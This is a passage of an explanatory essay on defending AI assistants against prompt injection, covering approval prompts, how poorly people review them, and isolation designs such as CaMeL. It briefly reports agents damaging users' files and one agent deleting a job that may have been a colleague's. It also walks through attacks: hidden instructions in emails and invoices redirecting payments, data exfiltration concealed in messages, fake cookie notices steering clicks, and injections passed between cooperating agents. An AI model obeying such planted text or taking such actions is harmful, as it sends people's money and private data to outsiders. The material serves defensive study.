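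The program should fill in these details itself. If the model writes the explanation, a hostile email in its prompt can influence the wording, and Ana may read that this is a routine payment her partner has already cleared. The amount and account should come directly from the stored request, and the payment history from the bank. The last column is harder to fill in because the software has to track each value's source as the value passes through the assistant.

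The approval window also has to fit everything that matters on the screen. In the WhatsApp attack, it showed the message "Hi!" followed by a long run of spaces, with the stolen conversations out of sight to the right. The programming tool Cursor hid its horizontal scrollbar by default, so there was little sign that the message continued. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter had to click "Details" to read the exact email before clicking "Allow". Hiding the text behind a click keeps the box tidy but makes it easy to approve a message without reading it.

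Even a complete request can be hard to understand. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that permission prompts rely on the user being able to work out what an action will do from something like a line of code. An account number is not much clearer to most people, so the comparison with earlier payments is worth including.

### Which actions need approval

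The usual criteria for requiring approval are how much harm an action could do, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether it sends information out. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* uses roughly the same criteria. It says an action may need extra review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. Its examples include sending a message or invitation, editing a record, changing who has access to something, and buying things.

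Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a severity scale to grade past incidents, not to decide when to ask for approval. A fully reversible change to the user's own workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scores 10. The scale suits programming, but an email that ruins one person's reputation would be hard to place on it.

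The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets toolmakers attach four hints to a tool, according to a March 2026 post on the MCP blog: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A program might skip approval for a read-only tool and require it for a destructive one. If a tool has no hints, the program should assume the worst. The hints are only useful if the user trusts whoever wrote them, because a hostile toolmaker can label a tool read-only even though it deletes files.

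The protocol's hints also describe effects on other people poorly. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, and an email is additive because it deletes nothing, so an honest developer could mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive. The hint about the outside world is more relevant, but the maintainers discuss it mainly as a warning about what a tool might bring back. A tool that only reads can still leak data through the web address it fetches, as in the ReLeak attacks.

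### How much one approval covers

The narrowest approval covers a single call. A broader one covers a task or a session. When colleagues use Claude in a shared channel, for instance, Anthropic has it ask the owner of a connected account for approval before a task first uses that account. Only the owner can see the prompt. A standing rule lasts until someone removes it.

The details of a standing rule matter more than its duration. Suppose Ana allows all payments under €500. An outsider could get the assistant to make ten payments of €480 and take €4,800 without breaking the rule. If she allows payments only to Ben's known account, up to €500 a month, the outsider gets nothing, and a mistake costs her at most €500 a month, which Ben would probably return. People don't always write such careful rules. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line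 version had written a standing rule for commands. About 5% allowed any command outright, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command.

Users can also approve a whole plan. In the older version of Claude's browser extension, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, Claude lists the websites it intends to use and the approach it will take. Once the user agrees, Claude keeps to that plan but still asks before steps such as downloading a file. People seem to engage more with plans than with single requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and 3% of the individual requests. Some of that gap must exist because rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes, but it still suggests that users read the plans.

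The assistant writes the plan before opening Ben's email, so the plan can include "pay the amount on the invoice" but not the amount or the account. If Ana approved only the plan, whoever wrote the email would determine both. She needs to approve the payment itself once those values are known.

Approving a draft avoids this because the draft already contains the final text. In the strictest version, she sends the text herself, and no tool can send it for her.

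### Delayed sending and undo

An approval step holds an action until the user agrees to it, whereas delayed sending lets the action go ahead unless the user objects in time. Gmail's "Undo Send", for example, delays sending a message for up to 30 seconds.

A 30-second delay before sending is enough for a person who has just pressed Send and noticed a mistake, but it is nearly useless when an assistant is working in the background. If the assistant sends an email at a random moment and Ana looks at her phone once an hour, the chance that she looks during those 30 seconds is 30/3,600, or about 0.8%. The delay would have to last until she next checks, ideally with a notification. This might work well for Ben's invoice, since holding the payment until tomorrow would do no harm if it isn't due until Friday. It would not work for a message about a meeting that starts in ten minutes.

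Undo comes after the action, and it works best on things that belong to the user. Ana can take a file out of the trash or restore an old version of a private document. With other people involved, software can often reverse the record but not the effect:

- A recipient who has read an email still knows what was in it, even if the sender manages to recall the message.
- Version history can restore a shared spreadsheet, but a colleague may already have quoted the wrong figures to a client.
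- Reinstating a cancelled meeting doesn't give people back the train tickets they have returned.
- A bank transfer to the wrong person often comes back only if that person or their bank cooperates.

Undo is a reasonable substitute for approval when the assistant files Ana's mail or tidies her calendar. For payments and disclosures, she has to be able to stop the action before it happens. A short delay after she approves can still give her a second chance to catch a mistake.

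### What products require in late 2026

ChatGPT offers up to four settings for connected apps, depending on the account. It can ask before everything, read freely but ask before making changes, carry out low-risk actions without asking, or never ask. The last setting isn't in the standard account-wide menu, though it may be available for individual apps. When ChatGPT asks, the user can refuse, allow the action once or, in some cases, always allow it. Members of managed workspaces don't get "Always allow" for these requests, and nobody gets it for actions that need extra safety review.

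Some of OpenAI's newer features narrow the approval further. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) describes a plugin that by default sends a text only after the user has approved the message and its recipients. The user can waive this for one chat at a time, which lets ChatGPT send any message to the people in that chat. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* treats connecting an account and confirming a financial transaction as separate steps, so linking a broker doesn't authorise a trade. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that Codex, the company's programming agent, always needs approval to call tools marked as destructive.

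The approver doesn't have to be a person. In OpenAI's Codex, an automated reviewer can judge the requests that would otherwise go to the user. This doesn't change the agent's underlying permissions.

Anthropic has made automated review the default. Claude Code switched for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow within days. It justifies the change largely by pointing to how poorly people review requests. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email, unless it is in Auto mode. In Auto mode it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the email or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. In 2023, Willison considered automatic approval of low-risk actions and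 said that it made him very nervous, because attackers look for the cases that such a system misjudges.

Claude Code's automated check takes some account of other people. By default, it blocks messages containing sensitive details that the user didn't authorise for that recipient. For work involving money or "messages sent as you", Anthropic's browser guide still advises users to watch closely or return to manual approval. The browser extension also bans some actions, including purchases and permanent deletions, even if the user approves them. Anthropic lets organisations' administrators set similar limits by marking each tool in a connected service as always allowed, needing approval or blocked.

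When a TechRadar reporter asked Google's Gemini to send an email, it replied that it couldn't but could help with a draft, which leaves the user to send it. Gemini's Task mode, however, can pay bills and book appointments. Microsoft's Copilot assistant in the programming editor VS Code prompts the user before using any tool that isn't marked as read-only. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers a mode that leaves only read-only tools available, but only about 17% of users turn it on, according to the MCP maintainers.

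In the July 2026 version of the standard, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call, and that programs show the inputs before the call to prevent leaks. Both are marked "SHOULD", which in technical standards means a recommendation. Model Context Protocol's overview of the standard requires the user's explicit consent before any tool runs, but adds that the protocol cannot enforce this. The maintainers report that most programs treat installing a tool as sufficient evidence that the user trusts it. In 2025, Willison advised treating every "SHOULD" on this subject as a "MUST".

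## How well people judge the actions they are asked to approve

An approval step protects people only if the user rejects bad requests. Ana can fail in three ways. She may click "Approve" without reading. She may read the request but lack the fact that would reveal the problem, such as a change in Ben's account number. Or she may see everything relevant and still agree to something she never asked for. These failures need different remedies. Sending her fewer requests might make her more attentive, but it wouldn't show her that the account number had changed.

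### Approving without looking

Anthropic's reported 3% rejection rate for Claude Code means that users approve 97% of individual requests. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither number proves carelessness, because if 99 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. To measure attention, researchers have to include requests they know are bad.

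Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, but it may also arise because people who click quickly get through more requests.

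Anthropic based its switch to automated review on these figures. The testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs, and people protecting their own work may well do better. But even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still approve more than half of them.

Researchers saw similar behaviour long before AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies of Android phones, which found that people paid limited attention to app permissions and often didn't understand them. It also summarises studies of browser warnings, which found that how a warning is presented affects how people respond, and that they pay less attention as they see the same kind of warning again (habituation). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) adds that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

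The findings on habituation probably transfer well to agent approval prompts, since these also interrupt people's work with a dialog. But the requests are harder to judge than phone permissions. A phone app asks for access to a known resource, such as the camera. An agent chooses its actions as it works, so the user has to figure out what each one will do and whether it belongs to the task. Better wording for a fixed list of permissions can't settle the second question.

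Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to flatter themselves in surveys, so they were probably less careful than they reported. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

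*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems. The reports cover only accidents that happened, so they can't show how many others the prompts prevented.

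### Reading the request and missing the problem

One of those uninformative prompts requested approval to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, so a user who reads the whole command still doesn't know what they are approving.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart on the website held two. Another task was to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated the youth price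 after failing to find it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps had looked reasonable, though reasonable steps can still contain a wrong number.

People also miss problems when they have the means to find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks and an agent that wrote the code. On some tasks the code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions had warned that those tests covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. The researchers traced where the other 43 attempts failed:

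| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only a general check, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Checked for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

One program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A sensible test with a cancelled charge didn't reveal the error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero. Ana could make the same mistake with Ben's invoice if she only compares the amount in the box with the amount in his email. That comparison is useful, but it doesn't tell her whose account will receive the money.

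Participants also tended not to realize when they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average, and failed attempts took 5.8. Reading a payment request is simpler than these programming exercises, but few people would spend ten minutes on it.

Outside text can also influence what the user reads in an approval request. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how often people notice that an agent is misleading them. They had 303 people do everyday and professional tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, with agents that the researchers had compromised. Of the participants whose only warning was a notice at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. The figure was 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with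 an alert that interrupted the work. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low rates overall. Participants who were confident they could spot problems did no better than the rest.

### Seeing the details and agreeing anyway

People may approve an action that goes beyond their task even when it is clearly described. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and payments. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Plain-language descriptions of the actions included the data, recipient or amount involved.

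One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action. They approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions, or 40%. Thirty of them let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which seems harmless. But 12 let it buy travel insurance for $12, the same number let it read private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. If the phone call is excluded, they approved 32% of the unrequested actions.

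Participants allowed 94% of the necessary actions, which suggests they weren't clicking blindly. But they decided quickly, taking 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per decision. Another group set standing rules beforehand and mostly told the assistant to ask them. When it asked, 33 of the 35 approved at least one unrequested action.

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but some participants may have wanted the airport lounge pass, and no real money or messages were at stake. The 40% therefore overstates how often people would regret their approval. Still, in the group that decided everything, outcomes matched participants' earlier stated preferences for the same actions only about 75% of the time. When an offer looks helpful in the middle of a task, people seem to approve it even if they might not have done so in advance.

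### How repeated requests add up

Even a good reviewer lets something through eventually. Suppose Ana misses a bad request with probability *m*, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* bad requests gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a reviewer misses 10% of bad requests, the chance that she misses at least one of 20 bad requests is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the software stops the assistant after three requests, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

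The formula counts only bad requests. If one request in 100 is bad and Ana misses a tenth of those, each request has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing harm, and the chance that at least one of 1,000 requests causes harm is about 63%. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, so a developer could reach 1,000 requests in a few weeks or less.

The cap also depends on a competent reviewer. At the 86.4% miss rate from Anthropic's test, at least one of three bad requests would get through more than 99% of the time. A cap could still help by keeping reviewers from getting tired, if fatigue caused the fall from 17% to 5%.

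Ana's misses may not be independent. She may be distracted all afternoon, or she may misjudge one kind of request every time. The table shows three patterns of misses that each average 10%.

| How Ana's misses occur | At least one of 3 gets through | At least one of 20 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 27% | 88% |
| On half of all days she misses 20%, on the others none | 24% | 49% |
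| She misses either every bad request or none | 10% | 10% |

Correlation makes a day with no failures more likely, but an average of two out of 20 still get through, so the failures fall on fewer days. In the last row, she usually stops everything and one time in ten stops nothing. The cap then limits the damage to three actions but doesn't change the chance of a failure.

Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of error matters a great deal. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Differences between participants were less consistent. Of the 35 people who faced two hidden defects, six fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither, which is close to what chance would produce. Recent experience may also matter, since people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure but only one of 11 when a correct task came in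 between. This effect is uncertain because the second group had only six people.

A second approver is less useful when people tend to make the same types of error. If Ana and her business partner each miss 10% of the requests they should reject, and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if the same requests fool both of them, the second check adds nothing. Shared errors also help an attacker, who can reuse a request that has worked before.

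Some researchers try to reduce the number of approval requests instead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) do this in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, but they assume that a person would give each approval they count, so their results don't show how well people judge the remaining requests.

### What better requests can fix

The pizza order shows why the system, rather than the model's summary, should supply the values in an approval request and their sources. A program that read the cart directly would have listed two items. Anthropic applies a similar principle to its automated reviewer, which judges an action without reading the agent's explanation of it.

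Better presentation has limits, however. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. Li and colleagues similarly found that people who overlooked an attack often trusted the agent more after seeing its warnings. A tidy box full of details may lead Ana to think somebody has already checked them.

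Making the important check easy helps more. In Li and colleagues' cover-letter task, where participants could verify the result at a glance, the interrupting alert raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40%. In the email task, which was harder to check, the share rose only from 9.3% to 15%. If Ben's account number has changed, the approval request could include the phone number Ana already had for him, so she can call him to confirm the change.

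Dissanayake and colleagues suggest stating what the existing checks have not tested. Ana, for example, might see a line saying that nobody has confirmed the new account with Ben. She could then confirm it with him, as well as deciding whether the box looks right.

### Errors that no rule covers

Despite its poor detection rates, approval has an advantage over a security rule that blocks a type of action, because the user knows what they meant. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", a program running on shared computers. The agent chose the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, though it might have been a colleague's. A rule against deleting jobs would have blocked the user's legitimate request too. The user could have spotted the wrong name immediately, just as Ana could spot the wrong Ben. Anthropic's automated reviewer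 would block such a guess, but the company says the reviewer doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) provides some evidence that supervision helps. The study used 16 websites, each with a different manipulative design, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. Its 22 participants did half the tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent on the rest. Supervisors avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the 16 designs, equally often on four and less often on two. For the pre-ticked box, the avoidance rate was 80% for supervisors and 33% for people working alone.

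Part of that gain came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, on every site it either avoided the manipulation or stopped to ask the user. The five sites where it stopped are the best test of human judgement. On those sites, supervisors avoided the manipulation between 25% and 82% of the time, and did better than people working alone on four of the five. They often succeeded by halting a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they hadn't recognised the trick. But several looked at nothing on the page except the item the agent had chosen.

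### What a recorded approval proves

The other argument for approval is that it records who is responsible. If Ana approves the payment to Ben, a log can show who agreed, when, and to what amount and account. If something goes wrong, the log can be used to distinguish an action she approved from one the assistant took without asking.

It is much weaker evidence that she judged the payment to be right. Suppose 1% of requests are dangerous, and she approves 97% of the harmless ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, roughly the rates in Anthropic's two sets of data. After she clicks "Approve", the chance that the action is dangerous is still about 0.9%, so her approval gives an investigator almost no information about whether it was safe. If she caught 90% of dangerous requests, her approval would lower the chance to about 0.1%. The two rates come from different groups of people, so the calculation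 is only illustrative.

Dissanayake and colleagues similarly argue from their experiment that a final approval isn't enough for meaningful responsibility if the user never understood the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the usual step-by-step displays result in "an illusion of accountability". Recording only Ana's name in the log may also be unfair, because the developer decides how many requests she gets and what they contain.

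A better log would record what the box displayed, how long Ana had it open and how many requests she had already answered that day. Someone reading the log could then tell an approval given after two seconds, the sixtieth of the afternoon, from one that followed a phone call to Ben.

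## Keeping outside text away from the model that chooses actions

Approval works only if Ana notices the bad payment. Context isolation should prevent an outsider's email from producing one, even if she clicks "Approve" without reading. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe six designs based on the principle that once a model has read outside text, that text must be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can guarantee this with current language models. Each design therefore rules out some tasks, so the right choice depends on what Ana wants done.

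### Two kinds of request

Suppose Ana types "Pay Ben's invoice". Before opening Ben's email, the assistant can plan to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment. These steps are the same whether the amount is €480 or €520. If she types "Do what Ben's email asks", the steps depend on what the email says. Ben might want a payment, a copy of a contract or a different meeting time, so the assistant can't choose a tool until some model has read his message.

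Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give this difference an exact definition. A task consists of a request, a list of tools and a set of possible starting conditions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, such as all the mailboxes Ana might have. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each with its final answer, that would complete the task in condition *d*. The task is data-independent if

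*S*(*d*₁) ∩ *S*(*d*₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the mailbox contains. If no such sequence exists, the task is data-dependent. A sequence can refer to a value by name, so "pay VAR2 to VAR3" counts as the same step for every amount and account.

The difference also matters for security. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapt to their target. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to the text, as in Ana's second request, than when the user named the action. Ma and colleagues add that people typically leave something for the assistant to fill in. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that in an email and calendar assistant, the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on outside text. Both can be right if most everyday requests resemble the invoice request, where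 the user names the action and leaves the details open.

### Deciding on the actions before reading

The strictest assistant receives only Ana's own words. She types the payee, the account number and the amount, and the model turns them into a payment request. Outsiders can't influence the assistant because it never handles their text. But Ana has to open Ben's email and copy out the numbers herself, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid. She also loses this protection if she pastes in something another person wrote. Willison noted in 2023 that his two-model design has the same weakness, since it trusts everything the user enters.

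A slightly looser design lets the tools handle outside text but never returns their results to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call it the action-selector pattern. The model receives Ana's request and picks from a menu of actions that the developer wrote in advance, such as "show the latest invoice from this supplier". The invoice then appears on Ana's screen. Any instructions hidden in it have no effect on the assistant, because no model reads them. However, the developer has to foresee every useful action, and the assistant can't base a second step on the result of the first. The pattern suits a customer-service chatbot with a dozen standard replies better than a personal assistant.

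In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a complete list of tool calls from the user's request before it reads anything else, and the software permits only those calls. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the request is "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", and the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to John's address. Text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third action, but it can change the body of the email to anything. An outsider couldn't make Ana's assistant forward her bank statements while it was paying Ben, but the model that fills in the payment has read the mail, so it might fill in the outsider's account number.

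Security researchers call this guarantee control-flow integrity. It fixes which actions run, in what order and under what conditions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from data-flow security, which protects the values that go into those actions, such as the account number.

Some assistants commit only to a list of tools and leave the steps open. *The Same Zero* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo's banking tasks. No attack succeeded, but the assistant completed only 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. The undefended assistant had fallen for 4.3% of the attacks, so the defence made the assistant much less useful in order to stop a small number of attacks. A short list of tools doesn't guarantee safety either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could still move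 confidential ones to a public drive.

Deleting text that the assistant no longer needs is harder to place on this scale, because the model still reads the text once. In one example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount. The model converts the message into a database query. The software deletes the message from the prompt, and the model writes its answer from the query results alone. The deleted text can't influence the answer directly, but it may have influenced the query. For Ana, this would limit the damage from an email she had pasted in, but the assistant couldn't answer a follow-up question about the deleted text.

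### The two-model design

In Willison's two-model design, described in the opening section, the planner can keep making decisions after the system starts reading outside text. The planner receives only variable names, such as VAR2 for the amount on Ben's invoice, so an outsider's email can't add a tool call.

A false amount can still get through if the quarantined model misreads the invoice or if someone has altered the invoice. A thief with access to Ben's mailbox could add a hidden line telling any model that reads it to report €4,800 or a different account number.

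Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses this design with computer-checked proofs. In his formal model, an injection can only corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but that answer can depend on everything in the query, including secrets. If the planner sends Ben's email and Ana's bank statement in one query to find out whether she has already paid, a hidden instruction could cause the quarantined model to copy her balance into the payment reference. The quarantined model should therefore receive only what it needs for each question. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that it could also hide private information in a reply, using characters that don't show on the screen. Ana might then approve the draft without noticing.

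The design can't carry out the request "Do what Ben's email asks". The planner can have the quarantined model extract Ben's request, but the result is stored as VAR2, which the planner can't read either. Willison called his solution "pretty bad" when he proposed it. He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and he worried that one programming mistake would undo the protection by letting raw text reach the planner.

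### Letting numbers and fixed choices through

Willison allowed one exception. If the quarantined model sorts a text into one of several fixed categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the planner. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the planner whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list that the developer has vetted, but not free text, which could contain an instruction. The developer also has to limit the length of any list of values, since a long enough list could encode a message.

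One of three assistants built this way arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model reads the other person's messages and returns a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of one-hour slots. The planner compares these with the user's calendar and either proposes other times or books the meeting. The meeting's place and description stay in a variable that the planner can't read. In the attack, the other person asked for the user's whole calendar, which included the names of people at other meetings. An assistant without this defense leaked private details in 63% of the email exchanges.

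| Assistant | Tasks completed without the defence | Tasks completed with it | Attack success rate without it | Attack success rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Arranging meetings | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The method had almost no downside when a few numbers or times contained everything the planner needed. In bug reports, however, the plain-language explanation often matters, and the planner received the type of bug and its likely locations in the code, but not the report itself.

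This method makes Ana's second request partly possible. The quarantined model could classify Ben's email as "pay an invoice", "arrange a meeting", "send a document" or "none of these", and the planner could then follow a suitable procedure. FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues that the next section covers, does something similar. Its quarantined model first reports whether an email proposes a meeting, and the planner requests the details only if it does. Any request that isn't on the list is lost. The sender also controls which category the email falls into, so the list should contain only actions that Ana is willing to let a sender start. She could instead read the email herself and type "Pay Ben's invoice", which makes the request data-independent.

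False information still gets through. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge this but treat it as separate from prompt injection. Their shopping assistant has some protection because its quarantined model scores each product review from 0 to 10 and the planner uses the median, so one hostile review usually makes little difference. Ben sends only one invoice, so a median can't help. But because the planner can read a number, it could compare €4,800 with Ben's earlier invoices and detect that it is ten times the usual amount. It couldn't do this if the amount were hidden in the variable VAR2.

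Giving each document to a separate quarantined model limits the damage further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Each model reads one file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can be wrongly listed as an invoice, but it can't affect the result for any other file.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds a check on the values. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The two-model design hides the notes from the planner, but anyone who can edit them can still make the quarantined model return a different address. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction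 for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that he hadn't known about this flaw in his design.

In CaMeL the planner writes a whole program from the user's request, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Ana's invoice, a simplified version might be:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Ben Moreau")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
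pay(amount=bill.amount, account=bill.account)
```

The planner writes all three lines before any software fetches the email, and it never receives the email's contents. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the second line, it sends the email to the quarantined model, which must answer in a fixed format. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it. Because `bill` comes from `email`, it also counts as untrusted. The next section explains how these records combine.

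Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes each policy as a function that takes the proposed call, its inputs and the records attached to them, and returns "allow" or "deny". Ana's policy might permit payments only to accounts on her list of suppliers. An outsider's account number would then fail the check, even though the program was what she wanted. Willison suggests that the software could ask the user when a check fails, so that emails to known addresses go out at once and others wait for approval.

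Outside text can't change values that the planner writes into the program. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the example of an email whose subject and body come from the planner, while the quarantined model extracts the recipient's address from untrusted text. An injection can't change the subject or body. The address remains untrusted wherever the program uses it, so a policy can still block it.

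How well this protects Ana depends on the policy. If the thief leaves Ben's real account number in place and changes the amount to €4,800, the payment passes a policy that checks only the account number. A limit on the amount might catch it, but somebody has to think of that rule beforehand. If the policy treats every amount from an email as untrusted, Ana has to approve every invoice. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval tire people out. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, wrote that anything requiring end users to think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

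CaMeL can also protect the privacy of people like Ben. Extracting an amount from an email is easier than writing a program, so a smaller quarantined model may be enough, perhaps one that runs on Ana's own computer. The company that supplies the planner would then receive her request but not Ben's email.

### What CaMeL costs and where its guarantee ends

In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Others have measured larger losses. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four specialists. Task completion fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks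 in AgentDojo but finished only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a competing system, finished 59, though the adaptation may account for some of the difference. The loss evidently varies a great deal with the model, the tasks and how carefully the system is set up.

The losses occur partly because the planner has to write code for data it has never seen, whereas an ordinary assistant can look at a search result and work out its format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add descriptions of every tool's output format before CaMeL performed reasonably well. CaMeL is also slow, which *ToolFence* (2026) attributes to the time needed to write the program, rewrite it after errors and make extra calls to the quarantined model.

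Outside text can still influence which part of a program runs. Ana's program might pay an invoice immediately if it is overdue and otherwise schedule it for its due date. Ben's email can't add a third possibility, but a false date in it can determine which one happens. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They studied it in assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where the planner must prepare for many more situations. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for the AgentDojo benchmark. The isolated assistants kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

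In one attack, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The program includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the quarantined model returns the position of the fake one, and the click opens the attacker's website even though every action was in the plan. A policy is little help here because a click, unlike a payment, has no fixed meaning. The same tool call might close a notice or delete a file.

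The guarantee can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applications to Julie on Slack. The database held a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. This instruction didn't change the program of the agent that searched the database or the one that coordinated the work. But the coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent, whose planner treated the entire message as a user's request. The third agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outside address. With real data, this would have harmed the applicants, who had no dealings with any of the agents.

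The remedy was to give agents two channels, one for instructions and one for values that the receiving planner can't read. The interpreter kept tool results out of the instruction channel. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0% with the two channels. The test used a fixed set of attacks, none of which worked against GPT-5.5 even without a defence. The design itself is therefore stronger evidence for the remedy, because it removes the route that every successful attack on the separately protected agents had used.

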